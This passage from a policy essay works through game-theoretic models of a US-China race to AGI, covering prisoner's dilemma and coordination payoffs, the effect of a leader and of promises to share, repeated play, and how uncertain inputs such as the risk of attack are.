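Most of their expected gain therefore comes from a safer race. If acquiescence were worth only 20, the large sacrifice would gain 3 instead of 23. An official who agreed with their estimate of the risk of war but thought AI was easy to control would have only a weak reason to give up so much.

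### RAND's model of two equal countries

Published models of the race use more careful mathematics but address a different question. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that choose simultaneously between careful and accelerated development. Exactly one country builds AGI and gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or a war.

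Each country has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice. A careful country facing an accelerating one wins with a lower probability, *x*. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 8. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than 8. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

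| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is careful | 70, 70 | 50, 74 |
| The United States accelerates | 74, 50 | 62, 62 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 62 instead of 70. If *c* were 20, a country that accelerated alone would get only 62, so neither would want to accelerate if it expected the other to be careful. But each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because it would suffer the shared loss anyway. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and cooperation in it depends on each side being confident about what the other is doing.

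Fortune (2026) argues that the real competition is closer to a stag hunt, a coordination game in which hunters can catch a large animal only by working together, because one country's use of AI doesn't leave less for others. In RAND's terms, *A* and *B* would be close together. That is plausible for medical discoveries but much less so for military superiority, which is valuable only if the other side lacks it. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also rejects the usual framing and offers other game models.

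A believable promise to share narrows the gap between *A* and *B*. If the winner in the example gave the loser 10, the winner would end up with 90 and the loser with 50. The gain from accelerating alone would fall to 0.2 × 40 = 8, the same as the shared loss, so giving slightly more than 10 would make mutual care stable. If each country thought there was only a 50% chance that the winner would keep the promise, the winner would have to promise slightly more than 20.

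### Adding a leader to the model

Because both countries are identical in RAND's model, neither has a lead to give up. They also can't transfer chips, pledge assets or make the first concession. They can slow down by choosing careful development, but in the model this only avoids danger and doesn't reveal anything about what a country would do after winning. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs, private information and decisions taken in turn among the model's possible extensions.

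A small change to the example shows why a lead matters. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, 90% if only it accelerates, and 60% if only China does. The United States now gains just 6 by accelerating alone, less than the shared loss of 8, while China gains 12. China, the country behind, therefore starts the race, and the United States has to follow. The United States ends up with 80 and China with 44, instead of the 88 and 52 they would have had if both had been careful.

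The United States could remove China's motive to race by promising it slightly more than 20 if the United States wins. But this would leave the United States with about 72, so it would rather race. The bargain works better if both sides promise slightly more than 10. The United States would then expect about 82 and China about 58, which is better for both than racing. With these numbers, a leader should share only if its rival promises to share as well.

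This still assumes that each country believes the other's promise. The United States could make its promise more believable by setting up an escrow, but it gains only about 2 from the bargain, so it would be worse off than with no bargain if it lost more than that by setting one up.

### Playing the game repeatedly

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. While they wait, they earn income from ordinary AI. If one country ever accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating in every later round. This threat can support cooperation if careful development is worth more over time than mutual racing and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round.

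In the original example with equal countries, suppose that each earns 5 per round if both are careful and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 6. Both can then remain careful only if the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below two-thirds. Above that, the future income a country would lose by cheating is too small to deter it. The threat of punishment also works only if each side can tell when the other accelerates, which is why RAND emphasises verification. The chance of AGI is constant in the model, but if it rises as research advances, a bargain that is stable today may fail later.

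Root models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. In his basic game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries end up choosing sabotage. He then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes competition worse. In his model, only dangers that build up over time make cooperation possible.

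The two models differ on whether repetition helps, but they don't necessarily contradict each other, because repetition helps in the model by Abraham and colleagues only under particular conditions. If Root is right that mutual sabotage is the likely default, acquiescence is worth more than the main example assumes. Raising its value from 20 to 30 would increase the net gain from the moderate sacrifice to 2.5. But neither model covers how much a leader should give up in advance, so neither can replace the estimates in the main example.

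### Which inputs are more than guesses

The size of the lead is the easiest input to estimate, but the example depends on how much security the state loses by giving up some of that lead, so even the 5 is partly a guess.

Similarly, for exploitation, analysts can estimate how much faster China could train models with a given number of extra chips. But estimating the chance that it would break a particular agreement requires judging its intentions and how well the United States could detect cheating.

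The politics are easier to study, because polls and votes show some of what Americans would accept. The United States withdrew from the Iran deal after one change of president, which suggests that a one-in-four chance of collapse could well be too low for a deal that has to last several terms.

By contrast, any percentage for the risk of attack is close to a guess. IAPS's analysis could support a higher or a lower figure. It thinks China would probably have time to interfere with an American advance that took months or years. But it also argues that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, partly because countries can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks. If so, China would have less reason to attack.

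Simulated crises don't solve this problem. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The exercise can help officials think through a danger they had overlooked, but the higher odds of an invasion were the moderator's own judgement.

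The rise in acquiescence is probably the weakest input. No historical case can show whether China would slow its AI programme in return for a particular American sacrifice. The value of a slowdown depends on how dangerous AI is, which experts dispute.

Ranges are therefore more sensible than single numbers. Suppose a government thinks the moderate sacrifice could cut the risk of attack by anything from 1 to 8 points, with every value equally likely. If it made the sacrifice, it would lose 1 on average and have only a 36% chance of a net gain. If it could first find out how large the cut would be, it could make the sacrifice only when the cut was above 5.5 points, and would gain about 0.4 on average. The research would be worthwhile if its expense and any harm from the delay totaled less than that.
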